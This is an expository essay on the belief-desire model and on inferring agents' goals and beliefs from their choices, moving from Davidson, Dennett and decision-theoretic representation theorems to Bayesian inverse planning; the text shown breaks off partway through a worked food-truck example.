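# Inferring agents' goals and beliefs from behaviour: the belief-desire model and its limits

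## What does it mean to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires?

The belief-desire model is the view that people's beliefs and desires together explain and predict what they do. For example, a woman takes an umbrella when she goes out because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. The explanation needs both the belief and the desire, since she would have left the umbrella at home if she had expected a dry day or liked getting wet.

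Philosophers use the belief-desire model to explain what it is to act for a reason. Decision theorists use a mathematical version of it, and psychologists study how people apply it to one another. Machine learning researchers write programs that apply it in reverse, estimating an agent's goal from its recorded behaviour.

Inferring beliefs and desires from an action is harder than predicting the action from them. The woman may have taken the umbrella because she expected rain and wanted to stay dry, or because she expected fierce sun and wanted shade. She may also have thought her sister would be at the café and wanted to return it. A neighbour who sees only that she took the umbrella can't tell which explanation is right, because for almost any belief the neighbour assumes, some desire fits the action. Watching more of her choices helps, though inferring beliefs and desires together from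 choices is a problem in its own right.

### Two kinds of state

A belief is a state that represents how the world is. Beliefs often come in degrees, and it is then useful to treat them as credences, which are probabilities that the agent assigns. A desire is a state that disposes the agent to bring something about, given its beliefs. A goal is an outcome the agent acts to bring about.

Philosophers usually describe the difference between beliefs and desires with a metaphor, "direction of fit". In Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose a list says butter and the basket holds margarine. The mistake is in the list if the list is the detective's, but in the basket if it is the shopper's. Beliefs are like the detective's list and should change to match the world, while a desire is for the world to change.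 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) similarly compares beliefs to statements and desires to commands.

The metaphor of direction of fit is surprisingly hard to put in literal terms. Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the model, proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, whereas a desire tends to persist when the person perceives that its object is missing, and disposes them to bring that object about. *Belief & Desire* (Petersson 2000), a book-length defence of the model, gives counterexamples to the claim about desire. Some desires fade once it is clear that their object is absent. Others, such as the desire to go on being happy, last while the person already has what they want. Direction of fit is therefore a decent first sketch, but an account of the difference between belief and desire has to rely mostly on dispositions.

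The most widely held approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines desire by dispositions to act. Rival approaches tie desire to pleasure, to seeming good, to attention or to learning from reward. One objection to the dispositional approach is that a person can apparently desire never to have been born, although no action would serve that desire. Defenders can call it a mere wish. The objection still matters for inferring desires from behaviour, because such a state may not show in what the person does, whether it is called a desire or a wish.

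The umbrella problem also appears in the definitions of belief and desire, since each refers to the other. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a version by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On his account, a person desires something if they are inclined to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if their beliefs were true. They believe something if they are inclined to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if that belief and their other beliefs were true.

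Desires can also be final or instrumental. A final desire ("intrinsic" in the encyclopedia) is for something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental desire is for something wanted as a means to something else. The woman wants the umbrella only because she wants to stay dry, and perhaps she wants to stay dry only because she has a job interview. If she changes her mind about the weather, she will no longer want the umbrella, but she will still want the job. A desire can also be both final and instrumental. A father may want his daughter to be well for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she is not.

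### Reasons as causes

The modern form of the model dates from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason. He uses "pro attitude" broadly, to cover wants and urges but also moral views, social conventions and a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, even if the person never thinks it worth acting on.

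A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. He flipped the switch because he wanted the light on, but that desire gave him no reason to alert the prowler. An observer inferring his goal must therefore identify the description under which he acted, and the movement of his hand does not show which one that is.

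The second half of the account is that the primary reason causes the action. Many philosophers of the time denied this. They held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern that makes sense of it, as when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, and that causes play no part in the explanation. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. For example, a man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will achieve this, but exercise only to please his doctor. For Davidson, the difference is whether the desire and belief caused the action, and he saw no other good way to explain it.

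The woman with the umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, and also want to return the umbrella to her sister. She has both belief-desire pairs, but only one may have caused her action. She might herself be wrong about which one it was. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and who is mistaken about which motive led to the act.

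One objection to the causal view was that causes need laws, and there is no law that people with a given reason will act on it. Davidson agreed that there are no such laws, but argued that someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. A causal claim requires only that some law covers the case, and that law may use only the terms of physics or neurology. This argument persuaded most of the field. The chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for the reversal, and many now treat the causal view as obvious.

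### Can a belief motivate by itself?

Many people who accept the model also accept a stronger claim, the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, who wrote that reason is the "slave of the passions". The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a version with two parts. The first is that action requires a desire, and that no mental state beyond that desire and a belief about means is necessary. On this view, believing that it will rain doesn't make someone take an umbrella unless they also have a relevant desire, such as wanting to stay dry. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises.

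The usual argument that motivation requires desire relies on direction of fit. To be motivated is to have a goal, and having a goal is being in a state that the world must change to satisfy, which is what a desire is. Opponents answer that a judgement about what is good or obligatory can also move a person. For example, someone may return a borrowed umbrella because she thinks she ought to, though she feels no wish to do it. A Humean can reply that she wants to do what she ought. That reply is always available, which is slightly worrying, because if any state that moves a person counts as a desire for that reason, the theory is close to true by definition. The theory is more informative when there is independent evidence of the desire, such as what she feels or what she does on other days. Some philosophers also doubt that beliefs and desires are enough, and add intentions or habits.

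### The intentional stance

Davidson began from the explanation of single actions, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett began from prediction. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the make-up and assumes that the thing will work as designed. People use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

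1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, credit it with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want on the same basis. For people the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and goes on to whatever they believe is a means to these.
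4. Predict that it will do what would further its goals if its beliefs were true.

The word "ought" matters here because Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards as circumstances require. He allows false beliefs and self-destructive desires, but each needs a special explanation of how the agent came by it. Starting from rationality is a sensible default for an observer who knows little, but it means assuming rationality before seeing any behaviour. Dennett leaves the hard cases of irrationality for another occasion.

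Predictions based on beliefs and desires are often imprecise. A chess player usually has many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, so we can narrow down the options but cannot always predict the exact move. We could not predict a politician's exact words either, but we may well predict which side the politician will take.

The strategy can be applied to any object, but it does not always add predictive power. Dennett gives the example of the lectern he is speaking from. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. But everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the strategy adds a great deal of predictive power, and often no other method is practical.

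### Inner causes or good predictions?

Dennett contrasts two views of belief, realism and interpretationism. Realism is a natural view on which a belief is a thing in the head. A person either believes there is milk in the fridge or doesn't, and on this view a good enough brain science could settle which, even if the person refused to talk. Dennett compares the question to asking whether somebody has a virus. On interpretationism, it is more like asking whether somebody has style.

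The best-known realist account is Jerry Fodor's. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report it, a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if it posits states that have content (they can be true or false, satisfied or not), have causal powers, and mostly fit common-sense generalisations. On this view, beliefs and desires are the internal states that produce behaviour, and good predictions are evidence that they exist.

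For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable in this way, reliably and across a great range of behaviour. An obvious objection is that this makes belief depend on the observer. Superhuman Martian physicists could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from the particles alone, without attributing any beliefs to him. Dennett replies that they would miss something real. The broker could have ordered his 500 shares of General Motors in endlessly many ways, using other finger movements or other words, with the same effect on the market. An observer can see what those ways have in common only by describing him as wanting the shares. Whether the stance succeeds in predicting behaviour is an objective matter, even though an observer can choose whether to take it.

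Dennett regards the pattern in behaviour as established beyond doubt. He allows that the brain may also contain a second pattern, made up of inner states that match the beliefs piece by piece. He thought some version of this likely, but insisted that it was an open empirical question. So the two camps can agree about nearly every ordinary case.

The difference can be easier to see in a program. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting a language model to a stored memory in plain English. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it went round town inviting everyone and asking what they would like to do there. An interpretationist can point to its conversations, which make little sense unless it wants to plan the party. A realist of Fodor's kind can look in its memory and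 find a sentence that has the right content and helps to cause the behaviour. Both tests support attributing the desire to the character. With a brain, the realist cannot read the inner state directly and has to infer it from outside.

Strong realists and Dennett disagree about people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. A strong realist thinks such a person has definite beliefs that the observer cannot make out, while Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. If two interpretations predict everything a person does equally well, and better than any other, a realist will say there is a further fact about what the person believes that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Dennett thinks there need not be such a fact.

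### The model in mathematical form

Neither a primary reason nor Dennett's procedure includes a way to weigh one desire against another. The woman wants to stay dry, but she also wants her hands free. Davidson saw the gap: a serious theory that predicts action from reasons, he wrote, would have to measure the relative force of competing beliefs and desires. Decision theory does it with expected utility:

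EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an action, and the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, such as rain or no rain. P(s) represents belief as the agent's credence that s is true. U(a, s) represents desire as a number for how highly the agent ranks the result of doing a in state s. A rational agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the woman assigns a utility of −1 to carrying the umbrella and −10 to getting soaked, and her credence in rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of −1 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × −10 = −6, so she takes it. If her credence in rain were 0.05, leaving it would have an expected utility of only −0.5, so she would leave it behind. Now suppose a second woman has a credence of 0.6 in fierce sun, and assigns −10 to an hour in it without shade and −1 to carrying the umbrella. Her expected utilities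 are the same as the first woman's were when her credence in rain was 0.6, so she also takes the umbrella.

Most behaviour is a series of choices in which each one changes what is possible next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process:

M = (S, A, T, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. On a walk to work, the state might include where the woman is, whether it is raining and whether she has the umbrella. T would include the chance that a shower starts in the next minute.

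What the agent does is its policy, the formal counterpart of behaviour:

π(a | s) = the probability of choosing action a in state s

What it wants is in the reward function, which scores states and actions:

R(s, a) = the reward for doing a in state s

R might be −10 for every minute of walking in the rain uncovered and −1 for every minute of carrying an umbrella. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count:

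G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of G from every state.

The reward function corresponds to final desires. The model doesn't need to represent instrumental desires separately, because they follow from its other parts. She wants the umbrella in the sense that having it at the start of a wet walk raises her expected total reward, even though carrying it has a negative reward.

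Beliefs are harder to represent. In the basic model, T describes the real world, and modellers usually assume that the agent knows T and can see which state it is in, so it has no false beliefs. To model a woman who has misread the forecast, one has to give her her own world model, a second set of transition probabilities that may differ from the true ones. If she cannot see which state she is in, she also needs credences over the states.

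The discount factor γ could count as part of an agent's desires, as a measure of impatience, or as part of its beliefs. Suppose a perfectly patient agent believes that at every step there is a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends, with no reward after that. Its expected total reward is the same as the discounted sum for an impatient agent, so the same policies are optimal for both.

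## How can beliefs and desires be worked out together from choices?

A neighbour who sees the woman take her umbrella can learn something about her desires if he already knows what weather she expects. She takes it when

p × s > c

where p is her credence in rain, s is how much she minds a soaking and c is how much she minds carrying the umbrella. If he knows that p is 0.6, he can conclude that she minds a soaking more than 1.67 times as much as carrying the umbrella. If he knows instead that she minds it ten times as much, he can conclude that her credence in rain is above 0.1. If he knows neither, he is stuck. She may be nearly sure of rain and only mildly bothered by it, or think it a one-in-a-hundred chance and dread it.

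Davidson described the same circle. A choice depends on both how much the agent values the possible consequences and how strongly she believes they will follow. Decision theorists try to break the circle with carefully designed bets, and philosophers of language with assumptions about what a reasonable person would believe.

### Ramsey's bets

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described the bets in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains that he saw a degree of belief as a cause of action and thought it had no precise meaning without a way to measure it. His method starts with a belief whose strength an observer can establish without knowing how much the agent wants anything.

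Suppose the woman would rather have a restaurant voucher than a pencil, and does not care in itself how a certain coin lands. (Ramsey's term for a proposition of this kind is "ethically neutral", though it has little to do with ethics.) An observer offers her two gambles. One pays the voucher on heads and the pencil on tails, and the other pays the pencil on heads and the voucher on tails. If she is indifferent between them, her credence in heads, h, satisfies

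h·u(voucher) + (1 − h)·u(pencil) = h·u(pencil) + (1 − h)·u(voucher)

which simplifies to (2h − 1)(u(voucher) − u(pencil)) = 0. She prefers the voucher, so the second bracket is not zero, and h must be 0.5.

The observer can now use the coin to measure her desires. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the algebra. Suppose she is indifferent between a gamble that pays prize 1 on heads and prize 4 on tails, and one that pays prize 2 on heads and prize 3 on tails. The halves cancel, leaving u₁ − u₂ = u₃ − u₄, so the observer can tell when two gaps in utility are equal. In particular, a prize that she values as much as a coin toss between two others lies halfway between them in utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so the observer can set the pencil at 0 and the voucher at 100 and look for prizes in between.

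| Prize | She values it as much as a coin toss between | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil | (set as the zero) | 0 |
| Scarf | the book and the pencil | 25 |
| Book | the voucher and the pencil | 50 |
| Chocolates | the wine and the book | 62.5 |
| Wine | the voucher and the book | 75 |
| Voucher | (set at 100) | 100 |

With this scale the observer can measure her credence in anything she will bet on. He offers her the voucher if it rains tomorrow and the pencil if it doesn't, and finds that she values this bet exactly as much as the wine. The wine's utility must then equal p·u(win) + (1 − p)·u(lose), which rearranges to

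p = (u(sure) − u(lose)) / (u(win) − u(lose)) = (75 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.75

The neighbour can check this credence with different prizes. At 0.75, a bet that pays the wine if it rains and the scarf if it doesn't should be worth 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 25 = 62.5 to her, the same as the chocolates. If she instead values the bet the same as the book, the formula gives a credence of (50 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 0.5, and no single credence fits both choices. If she does value it the same as the chocolates, he can return to her umbrella choice and conclude that she minds a soaking more than 1.33 times as much as carrying the umbrella.

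The method assumes that she maximises expected utility, gets no thrill from gambling, and believes the observer will give her what he promises. He is therefore relying on one of her beliefs before he has measured any. Philosophers have questioned whether ethically neutral propositions exist, but the idealisation seems harmless enough for a coin toss and a pencil.

### Utilities from lotteries

Later theorists replaced Ramsey's sketch with representation theorems. A representation theorem lists axioms about preferences and proves that, for anyone who obeys them, there are utilities (and, in some versions, credences) such that the person prefers whatever has the higher expected utility.

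John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in 1944. Their agent ranks lotteries whose chances are given, such as a 40% chance of a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four axioms. Completeness means she can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery that yields either A or C is as good to her as B. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two she prefers.

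If she obeys all four, her utilities are unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning any other function that fits has the form a·u + b, with a above zero. An observer can therefore say that one gap in her utilities is three times another, but not that she wants a holiday in Cardiff more than somebody else does, even if the two rank every lottery identically. He also learns nothing about her beliefs, because the theorem takes the probabilities as given.

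Many people break the independence axiom in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised. A draw has 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ because L₂ is certain, but prefer L₃ to L₄. The first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utilities for money satisfy both, so an observer cannot use the theorem to interpret such a person's choices. The observer could make the choices fit by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a separate and worse outcome, but an observer who redescribes outcomes freely enough can make any behaviour maximise some utility.

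### Beliefs from preferences

The statistician Leonard Savage went further in 1954 and derived the probabilities too. His agent ranks acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. If she would rather receive a good prize if it rains than if it snows, Savage takes her to think rain more likely. One of his axioms requires that changing the prize does not change which event she would rather bet on. Another, the sure-thing principle, is close to independence and requires her to compare two acts without considering states in which they have the same outcome. A third, state neutrality, requires her to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state. Savage proved that an agent who obeys all his axioms has exactly one probability function, and utilities that are unique up to a positive linear transformation.

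This solution to the circle is less complete than it looks, because the agent has to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including very strange acts such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll in dry weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports an objection by Luce and Suppes that if total bliss for everyone is an outcome, some act must produce it in every state, even one in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. Nobody can observe a choice like that, and it is hard to see what a preference about it would be.

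The sure-thing principle also makes sense only if the agent thinks her acts do not affect which state occurs. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit, and the observer defines the states as how long she lives. Quitting changes how likely those states are, so the observer needs other states, such as how her body reacts to smoke. To pick suitable ones, the observer has to know what she believes her acts can influence, but the method is meant to discover her beliefs without assuming any of them.

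### When a prize is worth more in the rain

An observer can also misread an agent who obeys all of Savage's axioms. Suppose the woman's restaurant voucher is for a table in a garden, and is worth 100 to her on a dry day but only 50 on a wet one. Her credence in rain is still 0.75. A bet that pays the voucher if it rains is now worth 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 to her, so an observer who assumes that the voucher is always worth 100 will put her credence at 0.375 and wrongly conclude that she expects a dry day.

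The problem of state-dependent utility is that different combinations of credences and utilities can lead to the same choices. Each state contributes its credence times its utility to an act's expected utility, and choices depend only on the sum of these products. Suppose an act has a utility of 10 in rain and 6 in dry weather, and the agent has a credence of 0.5 in each. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Now lower the credence in rain to 0.25 and double every utility in rain. The credence in dry weather must rise to 0.75, because credences add up to 1, so cut every utility in dry weather by a third. The expected utility is still 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8. These changes preserve the expected utility of every act, so we cannot tell from the agent's choices which description is correct.

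In general, take any other credences Q(s) that are above zero wherever P(s) is, and set

U*(a, s) = P(s) × U(a, s) / Q(s)

Two pairs of probability and utility functions, P with U and Q with U*, fit an agent's choices equally well if Q(s) × U*(a, s) = P(s) × U(a, s) for every act a and state s. For example, someone who pays a high price for flood insurance may think floods are likely, or may find losing money in a flood especially awful. State neutrality does not remove this ambiguity, because it requires only that the agent rank outcomes in the same order in every state. She can prefer dinner to a book in all weathers and still care twice as much about the difference when it rains. Savage's probability function is therefore unique only if the observer also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, and the observer cannot tell from her preferences whether that is true.

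The observer can describe outcomes in more detail, replacing "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather", which is plausibly worth the same wherever it occurs. But Savage's agent must then rank even more nonsensical acts, such as one that delivers lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* instead changes the agent's options to strategies, which pair each thing she might observe with an action and a bet. Bets that give her the same utility whatever happens then leave a distinctive pattern in her choices, so an observer can find these bets and use them to work out her probabilities. However, he needs to know her preferences over a much larger set of options.

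### Probability and desirability together

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's strange acts by having the agent rank propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take my umbrella". She has both a credence in each proposition and a desirability for it, which Jeffrey compared to how welcome the news would be. The desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

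Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the matching theorem in 1966. It assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity, propositions that can always be divided more finely, and two further axioms called averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires "rain or snow" to rank between rain and snow. Impartiality is more technical, and Jeffrey admitted that "The axiom is there because we need it". Suppose rain and snow are equally unwelcome, and the woman is also indifferent between "rain or sunshine" and "snow or sunshine". Then she must think rain and snow equally likely, so impartiality requires her to stay indifferent if some other piece of good or bad news replaces sunshine.

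The theorem fixes much less than Savage's. If desirabilities have an upper or lower limit, many pairs of credences and desirabilities fit the same preferences. Setting the desirability of a certainty at 0, the alternatives are

P′(x) = P(x) × (1 + λU(x))

U′(x) = U(x) × (1 + λ) / (1 + λU(x))

for any λ that keeps 1 + λU(x) positive throughout. Suppose the woman gives rain a credence of 0.6 and a desirability of −2, and gives dry weather a credence of 0.4 and a desirability of 3. With λ = 0.2, and provided nothing she considers has a desirability as low as −5, the formulas give another woman:

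| | Credence | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, first woman | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| Dry, first woman | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Rain, second woman | 0.36 | −4 | −1.44 |
| Dry, second woman | 0.64 | 2.25 | 1.44 |

The two agents rank every proposition, including every act, in the same order, but one thinks it will probably rain and is mildly put out, while the other thinks it will probably stay dry and really hates rain. The products of probability and desirability again contain the information, since they have all grown by the same factor of 1.2. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains this by treating probability and the product as two measures that together define a plane. Preferences determine the plane, but they determine a single probability measure within it only in special cases, such as when desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.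 *Probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws propositions as arrows in two dimensions and rotates the arrows to get the other probabilities and desirabilities that fit the same preferences.

Economists who trust only what choices reveal have disliked the fact that the theorem leaves beliefs open. The philosopher James Joyce thinks it is right to do so, because reasonable conditions on preference should not be enough to determine beliefs. He also showed that uniqueness can be restored by adding the agent's own judgements about which propositions are more likely. Richard Bradley restored it by letting the agent rank conditionals, such as "if it rains, we'll go to the museum". I expect asking the agent to be easier than either proof makes it look, but an observer who relies on her answers about what she thinks likely is no longer inferring her beliefs from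 choices alone.

Even if only one pair of credences and utilities fits someone's choices under expected-utility theory, a different decision rule can fit the same choices with different degrees of belief. The philosopher Lyle Zynda imagined someone whose degrees of belief run from 1 for a certain falsehood to 10 for a certain truth, so that a credence of 0.6 becomes 9 × 0.6 + 1 = 6.4. If she subtracts 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying by utility, she makes exactly the choices of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that some theories which yield the same preferences describe different psychologies, so the difference is not always a mere change of units. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that representation theorems cannot establish what credences and utilities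 are. A follower of Dennett will worry about this less than a realist will.

Even an observer who knows an agent's utilities may not be able to work out all its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses treatments optimally and is right about their effects on its current patients. Two world models fit everything it does, but if its patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the best treatment differs between the two models.

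### Interpreting a stranger

Bets are of little use when the observer does not speak a person's language, because the person has to understand the terms. Davidson calls the task of understanding such a person from scratch "radical interpretation". His interpreter starts with the sentences that a speaker holds true. For example, a German speaker holds "Es regnet" true on certain occasions because of what the sentence means and what she believes about the weather. The interpreter knows neither, so he faces the same circle as in the umbrella example, with meaning in place of desire.

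Davidson starts from the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into coherence and correspondence. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent (coherence) and mostly match the world as the interpreter sees it (correspondence). If the speaker holds "Es regnet" true mainly when it is raining nearby, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Davidson assumes that beliefs are mostly true in order to find meanings, much as Ramsey fixed a credence at one half in order to measure utilities.

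The interpreter can discover particular mistakes later. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "yawl". He may have misjudged where the mast stands, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. His other remarks about boats can help the interpreter decide which, but only because the interpreter assumes that most of them are true.

In later work, Davidson added desires to his account of interpretation. The interpreter now starts from which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, and uses Jeffrey's theory to work towards the speaker's credences, desires and meanings. Jeffrey's theory suits this purpose because its agents rank propositions, but it also means that different combinations of credences and desirabilities can fit the same preferences.

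Davidson was a holist about the mind, which means he thought a belief has its content only as part of a large network of other beliefs and desires. Nobody can believe that her umbrella is in the hall without believing many other things about umbrellas and halls. An interpreter therefore cannot use a single action to test a single attribution. If the woman leaves the umbrella behind on a wet day, he can revise his view of what she expects, what she wants or whether she remembered that she owns one. *Davidson's Holism* traces how charity developed in Davidson's later writing into "triangulation", in which the interpreter relies on how he and the speaker respond to each other and to the same surroundings.

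David Lewis set the problem differently in his 1974 paper, also called "Radical Interpretation". Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts determine what he believes, wants and means. Several principles together constrain the answer. Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational and be ones he ought to have, given his life and evidence. The meanings of his words should then fit what he believes and wants to convey. Lewis therefore starts out relying less on language than Davidson does.

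Lewis's version of charity also handles reasonable mistakes better than Davidson's. If Karl has read a misleading forecast, he ought to believe that it will stay dry, and Lewis's interpreter credits him with that false belief. Davidson's interpreter can reach the same conclusion, but has to treat it as an exception to the assumption that people's beliefs are generally true. Lewis doubted that two quite different interpretations could ever satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he thought, this would only show that a principle was missing. The examples with rain and desirability suggest that he was too optimistic, at least when the evidence consists of choices. Charity can favour the woman whose credence in rain better fits the forecast, but it does so by assuming that she read the forecast sensibly.

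### Charity towards limited reasoners

The principle of charity can also lead an interpreter to overestimate how well people reason. Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, points out that an interpreter who assumes perfect reasoning should expect almost any student to do very well in a first-year logic exam, since the student wants to answer correctly and the answers follow from things she believes. On the same assumption, someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem, so no proof could surprise her. The representation theorems have the same problem. A sensible person might give a credence of 0.1 to the thousandth decimal digit of pi being a 7, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1 for a mathematical claim.

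Dennett replies that the interpreter only starts by assuming perfect rationality and can revise that assumption downwards. He also argues that some errors need no explanation in terms of belief. A newspaper seller who gives the wrong change through a momentary lapse, for example, has no reason for the mistake. Jago accepts this for the seller but not for a chess player who misses a winning line because he has limited time and can look only a certain number of moves ahead. The player knows the rules and can see the board, so the winning line follows from what he believes. His move was still reasonable given his time and abilities, and an interpreter should be able to explain why.

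It is harder to find a principled way to attribute fewer beliefs. Jago considers a proposal, based on the logician Jaakko Hintikka's work, that measures a person's competence by how many nested uses of "every" and "some" she can follow. An interpreter could then withhold beliefs that need more than that. But the proposal still credits her with believing every truth of simple propositional logic, however long, and it gives her one level of competence for all subjects. A mathematician may follow very difficult arguments in her own field and miss easy ones elsewhere. Removing the beliefs that take the most steps to derive also ignores this variation between subjects.

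Jago would rather the interpreter start from a small set of beliefs and add only what the person could work out with her limited time and memory. Everything else that follows from those beliefs is a commitment, meaning that if someone showed her the argument, she would have to accept the conclusion or give something up. This distinction seems right, and it lets a defender of charity keep perfect rationality as a standard for what people are committed to without claiming that it describes what they believe.

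Another reply is that the interpreter should assume people believe what he would believe in their place. Because his own reasoning is limited, he won't assume that anyone believes every truth of arithmetic. But his limits may differ from theirs. A chess grandmaster who assumes a beginner reasons as he does will expect too much of the beginner.

Building upwards has a related difficulty, because the interpreter needs to know how well the person reasons, and much of the evidence for that is her behaviour. A chess player who doesn't play a winning move may be short of time, or may be letting his daughter win.

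## How do observers infer goals and beliefs from watching someone act?

Davidson and Lewis thought an interpreter should attribute to a person the beliefs and desires that make sense of their actions, but neither worked out how much one action should change the interpreter's mind. Cognitive scientists have since turned the idea into a calculation and compared its results with ordinary people's judgements. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states "theory of mind".

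Many combinations of belief and desire can explain a single action, such as the woman taking her umbrella. An observer can still judge how plausible each combination was beforehand and how likely it makes the action.

### Planning in reverse

An observer who knew what somebody wanted and believed could roughly predict what they would do. Inverse planning runs that prediction backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a version for goals:

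1. List the goals the agent might have, and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out how likely the observed actions would be if the agent were planning to reach it.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each goal, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

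The second step needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent gets from a goal to an action. A perfectly rational agent would never waste a step, so a single stumble would rule out its real goal for good. The researchers therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, on which better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(a′))

V(a) is the expected value of action a, including its costs, and the sum runs over all available actions. The agent acts at random if β is 0 and nearly always picks the best action if β is very large. Inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart in machine learning, similarly infers a reward function from behaviour.

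In the 2009 model, the agent knows where everything is, so the observer only has to infer its goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum add beliefs in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). The agent can see only part of its surroundings, has credences about the rest, and updates them when something new comes into view. This situation is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The observer now considers possible combinations of beliefs and desires instead of goals alone.

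In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck is there that day.

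A small version of the calculation shows why. Suppose β is 1, each step reduces the student's total reward by 1, and his favourite truck is worth 10 to him. If his favourite is Mexican or Lebanese, the Korean truck is worth 5 and the remaining one 0. If his favourite is Korean, the other two are worth 0. He is nearly certain that one particular truck, either the Lebanese or the Mexican, is behind the building. The three possible favourites and two possible beliefs make six combinations, and the observer initially gives each a probability of 1/6.

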